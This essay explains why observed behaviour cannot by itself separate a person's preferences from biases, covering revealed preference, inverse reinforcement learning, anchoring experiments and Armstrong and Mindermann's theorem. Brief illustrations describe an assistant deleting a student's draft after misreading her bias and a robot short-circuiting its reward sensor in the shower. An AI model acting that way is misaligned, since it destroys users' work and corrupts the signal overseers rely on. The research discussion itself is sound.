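# Bias or Preference: Whether Behaviour Can Reveal a Person's Reward Function

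## Reward, bias and what behaviour can reveal

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists often try to infer what people want from what they do. This is harder when people make mistakes, because the observer has to decide which actions reflect what they want and which are errors.

Suppose a shopper hears a random number just before she names the most she would pay for a box of chocolates, and she offers more when the number is high. Psychologists call such a number an anchor, and they usually describe her as biased, meaning that she wants the chocolates just as much as before but the number has raised her offer. But someone could also describe her as perfectly rational. On this account, she likes chocolate and also likes to name a price close to the last number she heard, and she pays a little extra for that pleasure. This account sounds odd, but it predicts the same offers for every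 number and every box. The two descriptions differ on what would be good for her. Advice to ignore the number would help her if she is biased, but would deprive her of a pleasure if she enjoys staying near it.

### The terms

Most of the vocabulary for stating the problem exactly comes from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). Ana, an office worker who arrives ten minutes late to the Monday meeting every week, illustrates the problem.

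Ana's *policy* is the rule for what she does in every situation, including what time she leaves home on a dry Monday, on a snowy one, or on the morning of a job interview that may never take place. It covers far more than anyone has seen her do. Armstrong points out in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* that an observer who knew the whole policy would have nothing left to learn from behaviour.

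Ana's *reward function* gives each action in each situation a number that represents how much she wants it. Walking in on time might get 0.8 and walking in late −0.2. People can fail to get what they want, so predicting what she will do also requires a *planner*, which maps a reward function to a policy. The planner contains all of a person's rationality and bias. If Ana wants to be punctual, a perfect planner would have her leave early, while an optimistic one that underestimates every journey by ten minutes would make her late. People with opposite tastes can share a planner. A colleague who hates meetings and loves the cinema may underestimate journeys in the same way and miss the first ten minutes of every film.

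A *bias* is a systematic way the planner departs from maximising the reward. Those ten minutes are a bias if Ana wants to be on time. Anchoring may be another. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods.

A *decomposition* is a pair, one planner and one reward function, offered as an explanation of a policy. One could explain Ana's policy by the hopeful planner and a wish to be punctual, or by a perfect planner and a wish to miss the small talk before the meeting. A pair is *compatible* with her policy if the planner, applied to the reward function, yields exactly what she does. In symbols, p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R is the reward function and π is the policy. A perfect planner with a wish to be punctual is not compatible, because it would have Ana in her seat at nine. If Ana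 is late for other things too, the small-talk explanation works only if she also wants to miss the start of films and the first course at dinner. These additions look contrived, but they make the pair compatible again.

A quantity is *identifiable* if an unlimited amount of the available kind of data would determine it. Repeatedly weighing a packed suitcase on a bathroom scale identifies its total weight but not the weight of the clothes inside, because light clothes in a heavy case give the same reading as heavy clothes in a light one. These two possibilities are *observationally equivalent*, meaning that they predict the same data, so no amount of that data can distinguish them. A different kind of observation, such as opening the case, could.

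Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that the same situation can arise with people. They model a person who chooses repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs and misperceives a fixed share of the outcomes. For example, a diner might remember a third of her bad meals as good. She would then take a restaurant that pleases her four times in ten for one that pleases her six times in ten. Her choices would follow the same pattern as those of a diner with an accurate memory, the same starting expectations and the same way of learning, in a town where the restaurant really is that good. An observer who sees only which restaurants they choose can do no better than guess which diner is which.

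### Predicting a person and serving her

Predicting behaviour does not require separating reward from bias. Anyone who knows Ana's policy can predict when she will arrive without knowing why. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes two lines of research that take this approach. Reduced-form econometrics summarises how behaviour varies with circumstances, and imitation learning trains a machine to copy the actions in recorded examples. Researchers in both fields can work without inferring preferences, so they need not assume that people are rational.

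Judging whether a policy makes people better off takes more than predicting what they will do. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, long among the highest in the world, which had varied so little that past data gave hardly any guide to the effect of a cut. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated what Danish consumers want from their cars and computed how the market would behave under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on fuel would raise more revenue from cars, cut carbon emissions and improve the welfare of most citizens. The estimated preferences helped with prediction because the economists had seen only a small part of the consumers' policy (their rule for acting) and needed some way to extend it. The figures for revenue and emissions are predictions that Denmark could check by changing the tax. The claim about welfare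 also assumes that the purchases reflect what people want. If many buyers misjudge what a car will cost them in fuel, the same purchases may support a different conclusion about welfare.

The same question arises on a smaller scale when software gives advice. Rawat and Rust also report that researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Suppose one of those travellers always takes the coast road, although an inland road is quicker. Software can predict her next trip by assuming she will repeat the last one, but which route it should recommend depends on why she takes the coast road. It should respect her choice if she likes the sea, but tell her about the inland road if she has never heard of it.

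An assistant that misjudges a person's biases can do more damage if it has more power to act. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, loses sleep over it and still misses the date. She shows the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long work will take. An assistant that instead assumed, for instance, that she overvalues short-term pleasures might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing. It might then delete the draft so that she could write it again.

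### Revealed preference

Economists have traditionally assumed that people are rational and inferred their reward function, which economists call a utility function, from their choices. Paul Samuelson started this programme in 1938, hoping to free the theory of consumer behaviour "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in the economist Alan Isaac's lecture notes). Economists of the time widely thought that utility could not be measured (Beck, 2024, *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*), but anyone could record a purchase. In 1948 Samuelson wrote that "the individual guinea-pig, by his market behaviour, reveals his preference pattern", provided that such a consistent pattern exists.

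*Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) sets out the rule that a consumer who buys one bundle of goods when another would have cost no more reveals a preference for the bundle she bought. Samuelson's weak axiom requires that she never reveal the opposite preference. Suppose apples cost £2 and pears £1, and a shopper spends £9 on four apples and one pear. One apple and four pears would have cost £6, so she has revealed a preference for the apple-heavy basket. The next week the prices swap, and she spends £9 on one apple and four pears, although the apple-heavy basket would now cost £6. No stable ranking of the baskets explains both purchases. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat extended this kind of test to any finite record of prices and purchases, and gave the exact condition under which some utility function can explain the whole record.

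Samuelson's test is good at detecting inconsistency, but a person can be consistently wrong. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) divide the standard assumption into three parts: the person sees the options as they are, her choices maximise some ranking, and that ranking is the one she holds in her own mind. A record of choices bears directly only on the second. Rubinstein and Salant describe an employer who receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and picks candidate A. An observer concludes that he prefers A, but he ignores the contents and always takes the file on top. The observer could discover the error by noting the order of the pile and reversing it. In a harder example, they imagine a person whose every choice minimises her own happiness, perhaps through some fault in her mental "operating system". Her choices are consistent,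 so they pass Samuelson's test, but the ranking that explains them is the exact opposite of what she wants.

If we assume that people are rational, we have to treat their mistakes as preferences. On that assumption, the shopper likes high numbers and Ana dislikes small talk. Beck discusses a diner called Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she believes it is avocado cream. The simplest reading of her choice is that she wanted a mouthful of wasabi. Armstrong and Mindermann grant that revealed preference is often an acceptable approximation, but they object that a person can fail to reach an achievable goal without having wanted to fail.

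Some economists reply that they use "preference" only as shorthand for a pattern of choice and make no claim about anyone's mind. Beck rejects this defence, partly because of cases like Sam's. Anyone who expects her to order wasabi again will probably be wrong, so leaving out her beliefs makes predictions worse too. Rubinstein and Salant point out another problem. Economists who call one outcome better for people than another are talking about well-being, and a summary of people's choices doesn't justify that claim.

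The assumption has since spread beyond economics. Biechy and colleagues observe that AI systems that adapt to a user increasingly treat the user's behaviour as the truth about their preferences, and that developers train language models directly on people's choices between answers.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and noise

In machine learning, inferring a reward function from observed behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward, say 1 for winning a game of chess and −1 for losing, and the machine learns by trial and error to maximise it. For a task like cleaning a table, nobody knows quite what reward to write down, so an alternative is to infer one from a person who already does the task well. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the first methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000),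 assuming that the observed behaviour is optimal. Even under that assumption, the reward is not identifiable, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. For example, any behaviour is optimal if the reward is always zero. Armstrong and Mindermann regard the ambiguities that remain with an optimal agent as comparatively mild. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change what the agent prefers, and observing the agent in enough different environments can resolve the more serious cases. They argue that such observation does not necessarily resolve doubt about whether the agent is rational.

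Since people are not optimal, most later methods assume *noisy rationality*: a person may take any action, but takes better ones more often. In the usual version, the odds of an action rise exponentially with its value. If one route is worth one unit more to a driver than another, she takes it about 2.7 times as often, and if it is worth two units more, about 7.4 times. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) lists three standard assumptions in the field and notes that all of them treat the person as optimal apart from noise. Economists use the same formula for choice probabilities, as Rawat and Rust show, but in their models the person always takes the best action and looks erratic only because the researcher cannot see everything she sees. Variation that looks random could therefore be error, or the person could have good reasons that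 the observer missed.

Random noise does limited harm to the inference. Over many choices, the person still picks the best option most often, so more data bring the observer closer to the truth. A systematic bias, however, shifts choices in the same direction every time. If the graduate student's misjudgements were random, she would finish some papers early and others late, and the dates would centre on the one she was aiming for. With the planning fallacy, she repeatedly finishes late. An observer who assumes her errors are random will conclude that she aimed for the late date, and will grow more confident with each paper. Shah and colleagues note that noisy rationality gives no way to tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. The observer could make the correction only if he already knew that people underestimate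 such tasks.

People have long disagreed about where such knowledge could come from and whether anyone needs it. Armstrong and Mindermann hold that no amount of observed behaviour can decide between the compatible decompositions. Other researchers argue that many apparent biases are rational once one accounts for the time and effort thinking takes, or for the circumstances in which the habit is useful. Shah and colleagues try a middle way, assuming part of the model, for instance that people come close to doing what is best for them, and inferring the rest from data. A commenter on Armstrong's post doubted that any division into a planner and a reward function is the true one unless the person was built from those two parts, though some divisions may be more useful than others.

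## Anchoring written as a bias and as a reward

Some real people behave like the shopper who offers more for chocolates after hearing a high number. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes six experiments in which arbitrary numbers changed how people valued goods or unpleasant experiences, usually in money. The first used social security numbers and ordinary goods.

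### The social security experiment

At the first meeting of a market research course at MIT's Sloan School, Drazen Prelec showed 55 MBA students six products: two bottles of wine, a cordless trackball, a cordless keyboard, a design book and a box of Belgian chocolates. HuffPost's *The Fallacy of Supply and Demand* lists a 1996 Hermitage with 92 points from a wine magazine and a pound of Neuhaus chocolates among the goods. The students heard a short description of each product but weren't told the market prices, which averaged about $70.

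Each student wrote the last two digits of their social security number as a price, so a number ending in 23 became $23. For each product, they said whether they would buy it at that price, then wrote down the most they would pay.

The students' answers could cost them money. A random device determined whether a sale would depend on the yes-or-no answer or on the stated maximum, and each student could buy at most one product. For the stated maximum, the experimenters used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. They drew a price at random, and a student whose maximum was at least that high bought at the drawn price. Her stated maximum affects whether she buys but not the price she pays, so she does best to state it honestly. If she overstates it, she may have to pay more than the product is worth to her, and if she understates it, she may miss a chance to buy the product for less than it is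 worth to her.

This table shows the average maximum price in dollars for each fifth of the students, sorted by their digits. The last column gives the correlation between digits and price, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Product | Lowest digits | Second fifth | Middle fifth | Fourth fifth | Highest digits | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trackball | 8.64 | 11.82 | 13.45 | 21.18 | 26.18 | 0.42 |
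| Keyboard | 16.09 | 26.82 | 29.27 | 34.55 | 55.64 | 0.52 |
| Average wine | 8.64 | 14.45 | 12.55 | 15.45 | 27.91 | 0.33 |
| Rare wine | 11.73 | 22.45 | 18.09 | 24.55 | 37.55 | 0.33 |
| Design book | 12.82 | 16.18 | 15.82 | 19.27 | 30.00 | 0.32 |
| Chocolates | 9.55 | 10.64 | 12.45 | 13.27 | 20.64 | 0.42 |

Students in the fifth with the highest digits offered two to three and a half times as much as those in the fifth with the lowest. Based on the squared correlations, the digits account for 10 to 27 per cent of the variation in offers, depending on the product. Each fifth contained only about eleven people, so its average is rough. For both wines, the middle fifth offered less than the fifth below it.

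The same students were consistent in how they ranked the items, with more than 95 per cent pricing the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the lesser one. Ariely and colleagues explain the combination by supposing that people arrive with a range of acceptable prices rather than an exact figure. Take a student whose number ends in 25 and who might pay anything from $5 to $30 for the average wine. The question about $25 falls inside her range, so her preferences don't settle it, but she has to answer and happens to say yes. The rare wine must then be worth more than $25 to her too, because she values it above the average one. Her later answers will be consistent with each other and with the first one, which was close to arbitrary. If she remembers all her choices and sticks to them, she will pass Samuelson's test of consistency.

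The students may simply not have known what a trackball was worth to them, so the experimenters also tested anchoring on something people had already experienced. They had 132 people, mostly MIT students, listen to a 30-second high-pitched scream through headphones and then say how much they would have to be paid to hear it again. Before naming a price, some considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. The low-anchor group demanded 40 cents on average and the high-anchor group 60 cents, while people who had seen no anchor demanded 44. The difference persisted over nine rounds of pricing, although by then the participants knew the sound very well.

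### Attempts to repeat it

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, tried the procedure on UCLA students and found much weaker anchoring. Each participant generated a random number from 0 to 99 on a computer. For each of six goods, again including a keyboard, a design book and chocolates, participants said whether they would sell at that price and then named the least they would accept. Among 79 people, the correlations ran from −0.11 to 0.21, and only the one for a financial calculator was statistically significant. In a second experiment, 78 people named buying prices, as the MIT students had, and every correlation was close to zero. This time, people with high numbers offered about a third less for the calculator than people with low numbers. Another 108 people priced simple lotteries, such as an even chance of $100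 or nothing, and the random number had no detectable effect on their prices.

Fudenberg and colleagues still think anchoring is real, because in the first experiment people with the highest numbers asked higher prices for all six goods than people with the lowest. They conclude that the effect is small and fades when people are familiar with what they are pricing. They also mention a difference in design that might matter. They had dropped social security numbers because some people in a pilot worried about privacy, but some people may not see those numbers as arbitrary. In one earlier experiment by Chapman and Johnson, a third of the participants thought the anchor taken from their social security number was informative, and in another, 57 per cent thought the experimenter wanted it to influence them. Someone who treats the number as a hint is doing something different from someone who knows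 it is meaningless but is still influenced by it.

Researchers have also disagreed about what counts as a failure to replicate. In *One swallow doesn't make a summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the experiment with the unpleasant noise, found a weaker effect that was not statistically significant, and questioned the robustness of anchoring. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on their blog Data Colada, that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones. A non-significant result alone is weak evidence against the original effect, because an imprecise estimate can be compatible with both that effect and no effect.

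Pooling many studies helps with this. In *Anchoring in economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found a moderate correlation between anchor and price, smaller than the early studies had reported. The effect was stronger when the anchor was not random. In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten collected 2,601 effects on numerical judgements of every kind. On average, people who saw a high anchor gave answers about 0.8 standard deviations above those of people who saw a low one, a large difference by the usual conventions in psychology. But the effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, as it was at MIT.

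The evidence on whether real money weakens anchoring is mixed. Brzozowicz and Krawczyk (2022), in *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical*, ran three experiments in which some participants would really buy at the price they accepted and others only imagined doing so. In one, the product was a voucher for a portrait by an experienced artist, chosen because few people know what one should cost. Anchors substantially affected only the imaginary purchases. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides had found no discernible effect of financial incentives on anchoring, but, as Brzozowicz and Krawczyk point out, most of the studies they pooled used hypothetical decisions. Schley and Weingarten's pooled data suggest that incentives weaken anchoring, but their preprint, *50 Years of Anchoring*, also reports a new study of 1,968 people in which incentives did not weaken it.

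Other results are mixed. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, combined earlier data on buying prices with their own replications. By Brzozowicz and Krawczyk's account, they judged the effect generally robust but could not trace the conflicting results to differences in procedure. Brzozowicz and Krawczyk also cite Ioannidis and colleagues, who found no effect on the price of a bottle of wine and, in a small meta-analysis, none in studies with clearly uninformative anchors. Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky (2017), in *It's education, not gender*, studied 188 people from couples in Mannheim, few of whom were in work. Participants named a wage for ten minutes of sorting letters. Those who had first seen a worked example with figures of around 5 euros asked for 8.01 euros on average, and those whose example used figures a tenth as large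 asked for 4.45. The difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

Small samples probably explain much of the disagreement. Li, Weigel and colleagues (*Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects*, 2025) estimate that anchoring studies, including replications, routinely have no more than a 30 per cent chance of detecting the effect they look for. When such a study does find a significant effect, chance has usually inflated the estimate of its size. Li, Weigel and colleagues repeated a study that had reported a 31 per cent rise in bids, this time with a 96 per cent chance of detecting the effect, and their results ruled out a rise that large.

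When anchors do take hold, their effects can last. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) reports that showing people random anchors before asking for their beliefs still made a detectable difference 10 to 14 days later. The study measured beliefs, not prices.

The threefold differences at MIT were therefore probably larger than the true effect, and an obviously random number may have little effect on what people pay with their own money. A smaller effect puts less money at risk, but it is no easier to interpret, because an effect of any size can be described as a bias or as a preference.

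### A model with two numbers

Armstrong uses a simple formula for an anchored price:

price = ¾V + ¼n

Here V is the person's own valuation of the product, and n is the anchor. If the chocolates are worth $20 to the shopper and she hears the number 80, she names ¾ × 20 + ¼ × 80 = 15 + 20 = $35.

The MIT figures imply a weight close to one quarter. If the students' digits were evenly spread, the lowest and highest fifths differed by about 80 on average. Their offers differed by $11 for the chocolates and $40 for the keyboard, with the other goods in between, so each extra dollar in the anchor added between 14 and 49 cents to the offer, with an average of 27 cents over the six goods. The UCLA buying prices imply a weight near zero. The reasoning that follows works for any weight between 0 and 1.

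### The anchor in the planner

Suppose first that the number is a bias. Write a for the price the shopper names, and let her reward be

R(a) = −(a − V)²

With V = 20, she gets a reward of 0 for naming $20, −25 for naming $15 or $25, and −225 for naming $35, regardless of the anchor.

The square keeps the algebra easy and also suits the random-price procedure. Suppose the drawn price is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. If she names $35 for chocolates worth $20 to her, she loses money only when the drawn price falls between those two figures. That happens 15 per cent of the time, and she then overpays by $7.50 on average, so her expected loss is about $1.13. If she names $50, she is twice as far from $20, so the chance of overpaying and the average overpayment both double, and her expected loss is four times as large.

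A perfect planner with this reward would name $20. To get $35, the planner has to contain the bias, so it finds the best price and then moves a quarter of the way to the anchor. Here that gives 20 + ¼(80 − 20) = 35. For any valuation V and anchor n, it produces V + ¼(n − V) = ¾V + ¼n, so this planner and reward together fit every price the formula predicts.

### The anchor in the reward

Now suppose that she makes no mistakes, and that she likes to stay near the number she has just heard. Her reward has a second term:

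R(a) = −(a − V)² − ⅓(a − n)²

She loses reward by naming a price far from what the chocolates are worth to her, and also by naming one far from the anchor. The second penalty has a third of the weight of the first.

A perfect planner picks the price at which this reward is highest. With V = 20 and n = 80, the slope of the reward at price a is

−2(a − 20) − ⅔(a − 80)

The slope is zero at the best price, so multiplying it by −3/2 gives 3(a − 20) + (a − 80) = 0. Then 4a = 140 and a = 35. This is a maximum because the slope falls steadily as a rises.

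Computing the reward directly confirms it. At $35 she is $15 from her valuation and $45 from the anchor, so her reward is −225 − ⅓ × 2,025 = −900. At $20 the first term is zero, but she is $60 from the anchor, so her reward is −⅓ × 3,600 = −1,200. Her reward is therefore higher at $35.

For other valuations and anchors, the same steps give a = (V + ⅓n) ÷ (4/3), which again equals ¾V + ¼n. If the next box is worth $12 to her and she hears the number 4, both accounts predict that she will name $10.

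The second term concerns the price she names and doesn't change her liking for chocolate. This matches what Ariely and colleagues report from two follow-up studies, in which the anchor had no detectable effect on people's choices between the unpleasant noise and other unpleasant experiences. But the result doesn't favour a perfect planner over a biased one, because a bias that affects only the prices people name wouldn't change those choices either.

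### Everything in between

She could also be partly biased and partly fond of the number. Let L be the weight of the anchor in her reward, so that

R(a) = −(a − V)² − L(a − n)²

The best price is then (V + Ln) ÷ (1 + L). Let the planner find it and move a fraction s of the remaining distance towards the anchor. She names

(1 − s)(V + Ln) ÷ (1 + L) + sn

To agree with the formula, V must end up with a weight of three quarters, so (1 − s) ÷ (1 + L) = ¾. The anchor then automatically gets the remaining quarter. Solving for s gives

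s = ¼ − ¾L

Any L from 0 to ⅓ has a matching s between ¼ and 0. When L = 1/6, for example, the best price is (20 + 80/6) ÷ (7/6) = $28.57. The planner shifts this price by s = ¼ − ⅛ = ⅛ of the distance to $80. That distance is $51.43, and an eighth of it is $6.43, so she names $28.57 + $6.43 = $35.

| Anchor's weight in the reward (L) | Price she wants to name | Planner's shift (s) | Price she names | Overpayment |
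|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20.00 | 1/4 | $35 | $15.00 |
| 1/6 | $28.57 | 1/8 | $35 | $6.43 |
| 1/4 | $32.00 | 1/16 | $35 | $3.00 |
| 1/3 | $35.00 | 0 | $35 | $0.00 |

The algebra also allows values of L above ⅓. If L = 1, she cares about the anchor as much as about her own valuation, and the best price for her is $50. The matching shift is −½, so the planner moves her away from the anchor by half of the $30 between it and her best price, and she again names $35. On this interpretation, she loves high numbers but overcorrects for it, and offers $15 less than she wants to. We can rule this out only by assuming that people's errors pull them towards anchors and never push them away. That assumption is reasonable, but her prices don't show that it is true.

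These are all fairly sensible people. If we allow stranger planners and rewards, the same prices also fit degenerate decompositions, such as a shopper who wants nothing and whose planner copies the formula.

### Why more prices do not help

The anchor is part of the situation, so the reward may depend on it, and the planner can respond to it too. An observer who varies the anchor and records the prices can measure the combined effect very accurately, and will find that each extra dollar in the anchor adds 25 cents to the price. This gives him one equation with two unknowns, L and s, so he can't tell how much of the effect comes from the reward and how much from the planner. Testing more boxes of chocolates would only give him the same equation again.

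A rule that a reward must never depend on such details of the situation would exclude ordinary tastes. In *Anchoring vs taste*, Armstrong imagines a person who watches one of two film scenes before pricing a bar of chocolate. In one version, a character spins a wheel that lands on either £0.01 or £100, and the viewer offers £1 after the low number and £3 after the high one. In the other version, a character bites into the same kind of bar and reveals whether it contains nuts, and the viewer offers £1 for a bar without nuts and £3 for a bar with them. Most people would call the first change in price a bias and the second a taste. Because the prices follow the same pattern in both versions, this judgement relies on what people know about wheels and nuts.

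Some cases fall between bias and preference. Armstrong's *Three anchorings* also describes a shopper who will pay less for the same chocolates if the vendor is rude. One could call this a bias, since rudeness doesn't alter the flavour, or a reasonable preference not to reward bad manners. Armstrong expects nearly everyone to agree that the digits are a bias and that flavour is a preference, but to argue about the rude vendor. To separate biases from preferences, he adds assumptions about the person's internal workings, which cannot be inferred from the prices.

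### What the shopper should be told

Suppose a seller charges the shopper the $35 she names. If the anchor acts only through the planner, she overpays by $15, and a friend should keep the number from her or persuade her to disregard it. If the anchor acts only through the reward, $35 is what she wants to pay once she has heard the number. A friend who talked her down to $20 would lower her reward from −900 to −1,200.

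With L = 1/6, she would be better off naming $28.57. Her *regret* is the reward she loses by following her actual policy instead of the best one, and here it is about 48. If her friend assumed the whole effect was a bias and moved her to $20, her regret would rise to about 86, even though he was right that she had a bias.

The prices she names also can't show whether her friend should keep the number from her. Under the reward with L = ⅓, she gets −900 after hearing 80. If she hears no number, the second term presumably drops out, so she names $20 and gets 0. Under this reward, she is better off not hearing the number. But suppose she also gets 2,000 for the fun of hearing any number. This amount doesn't depend on the price she names, so it disappears when we compute the slope, and she still names $35. Her total after hearing 80 is now 1,100, so she is better off hearing it.

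Ariely and colleagues think the digits clearly distort what people will pay. They doubt that a price that follows someone's social security number could reveal a true preference in any meaningful sense, and they infer that a market that gives people what they choose need not make them better off. Yet their explanation makes it harder to say how much the shopper overpays. They suppose that people often have only a range of acceptable prices until something forces a decision. If she would have been content to pay anything from $10 to $40, she had no $20 valuation for the number to distort, so there is no baseline from which to measure the $15 overpayment.

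## The case that behaviour alone cannot fix the reward

The chocolate prices gave an observer one equation with two unknowns. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that he faces the same difficulty with any behaviour, however much of it he has seen. Their proof is very short because most of it follows directly from the definitions.

### The set-up

The argument starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, with the reward removed. This leaves a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, and a rule that gives the chance of each next state after each action. For example, suppose a commuter named Omar lives in a world with two states, a dry morning and a wet one. He can walk to work or take the bus, and the weather changes by chance whatever he does.

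A policy assigns one action to each state, so Omar has four possible policies. His policy is to walk when it is dry and take the bus when it is wet. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. Any function from reward functions to policies counts as a planner, even one that makes no sense or ignores the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann then assume that the observer knows the environment and the whole policy. No real observer knows this much, but the assumption makes their result stronger. If they had proved it only for an observer who had watched Omar for a week, that observer might hope to do better after a year. But if the complete policy doesn't determine the reward, watching Omar for longer won't determine it either.

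### Theorem 1

For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove the theorem, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p returns π when given R, as the theorem requires. The proof works for every R, so Omar's policy doesn't rule out any reward function.

The theorem also has a converse for planners, which is that if a planner can produce π at all, some reward function makes it do so. This is true by definition, but it shows that behaviour can rule out some planners, though no reward functions. For example, Omar's bus rides rule out a planner that makes him walk in all weathers, whatever he wants.

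Counting the possibilities shows how little the observer learns. Suppose we care only about which action Omar prefers in each kind of weather. There are then four possible sets of preferences. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each set, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 planners. Whichever preferences Omar has, exactly 64 planners lead to the policy he follows. If the observer starts out thinking all the planners equally likely, learning Omar's policy therefore leaves the observer just as unsure of his preferences as before. The observer could work out his preferences from the policy if certain that Omar does what he prefers.

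These two observers have the same data and differ only in what they assume about planners. Armstrong and Mindermann express the point in terms of probability:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summed over all planners p

The left side is the probability of seeing the policy if the reward is R. An observer needs this probability to infer the reward from the policy, but can't calculate it without first deciding how likely each planner is.

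### Three degenerate decompositions

Armstrong and Mindermann also construct three compatible pairs that exist for any policy. Two of them use a *greedy* planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state, or its opposite, which takes the action with the lowest. For Omar, the pairs look like this:

| Planner | Reward for what he does | Reward for the alternative | What it implies about Omar |
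|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns his policy whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | He wants nothing and acts mechanically |
| Greedy: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | He wants exactly what he does |
| Anti-greedy: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | He hates what he does and always picks the worst option |

All three accounts predict that Omar will walk when it is dry and take the bus when it is wet, but they differ on how well his life is going. He has no regret if he is indifferent, because he has nothing to lose, and none if he is greedy, because he already gets the highest reward available. On the anti-greedy account, he loses 1 every morning, and a friend could help him by making him walk in the rain.

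The double negative also works on sensible explanations. Suppose Omar enjoys exercise, dislikes getting wet and plans well. We would predict the same behaviour if we reversed the sign of all his rewards and gave him a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever he wants.

### Two milder ambiguities

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes two ways different reward functions can produce the same behaviour even when the agent is perfectly rational.

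One source of ambiguity is the choice of units. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, which come from subtracting 1 and dividing by 3. Adding a constant gives the agent the same bonus whatever it does, and multiplying by a positive number is like switching from dollars to cents. Behaviour cannot distinguish these functions, but this doesn't matter because they rank everything the same way.

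The other ambiguity comes from watching the agent in too few environments. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like square y a little and pass through y when this adds no steps. An experimenter can tell which is true by moving the walls. If the agent heads for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, y must be worth something to it, and the distances help the experimenter work out how much.

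Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can design any environment can recover the reward function as accurately as he wants, apart from its units. He lets the agent choose between pairs of states until he has found the best and the worst. For each remaining state, he offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent between the two. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble gives a 70 per cent chance of the best state, the remaining state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. He can test many states at once, so the number of experiments rises only with the logarithm of the number of states.

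Many researchers hold the planner fixed when they study this kind of ambiguity. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how much doubt about the reward remains under each of the most common models of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity instead arises because the observer doesn't know which model is right.

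### Why more environments do not help

Amin and Singh's method depends on the agent choosing the best option in every environment. If the agent instead always chooses the worst, it picks the state it likes less in each pairwise test, so the experimenter mistakes its worst state for its best. It also reverses its choices between states and gambles, so a state worth 0.7 is estimated at 0.3. After the same small number of experiments, the experimenter has inferred the whole reward function upside down, and nothing in the data looks inconsistent.

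Testing the agent in more environments can't remove the difficulty, because we can treat them all as parts of one large environment. Omar's policy already includes what he would do if the bus were free or the pavement flooded. Suppose the observer makes the bus free, and Omar starts taking it on dry days. He may care about the fare, or the word "free" may distract him from a walk he would have enjoyed more. Theorem 1 applies to the larger policy too, so for any reward the observer names, some planner connects it to that policy.

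A similar argument covers records of behaviour that contain chance variation. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two observationally equivalent worlds in which a person prefers different actions. If a procedure based on the records picks the right action 80 per cent of the time in one world, it picks that action equally often in the other, where that action is wrong. It can therefore succeed at most 20 per cent of the time in the second world. Any procedure will fail at least half the time in at least one of the two worlds, however long the record.

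### The price of not knowing

An assistant could give up on finding the true reward and look for a cautious policy that does tolerably well no matter what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) to show how badly this can turn out.

Everitt and colleagues study machines that receive faulty reports of their reward. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. The robot could bake cakes instead, but without information about how its sensor fails, it can't tell whether the reported reward for the shower or the one for cakes is false. In Armstrong and Mindermann's version, a person's behaviour replaces the sensor as a possibly distorted signal of what she wants.

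According to the theorem, whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible across all policies and reward functions.

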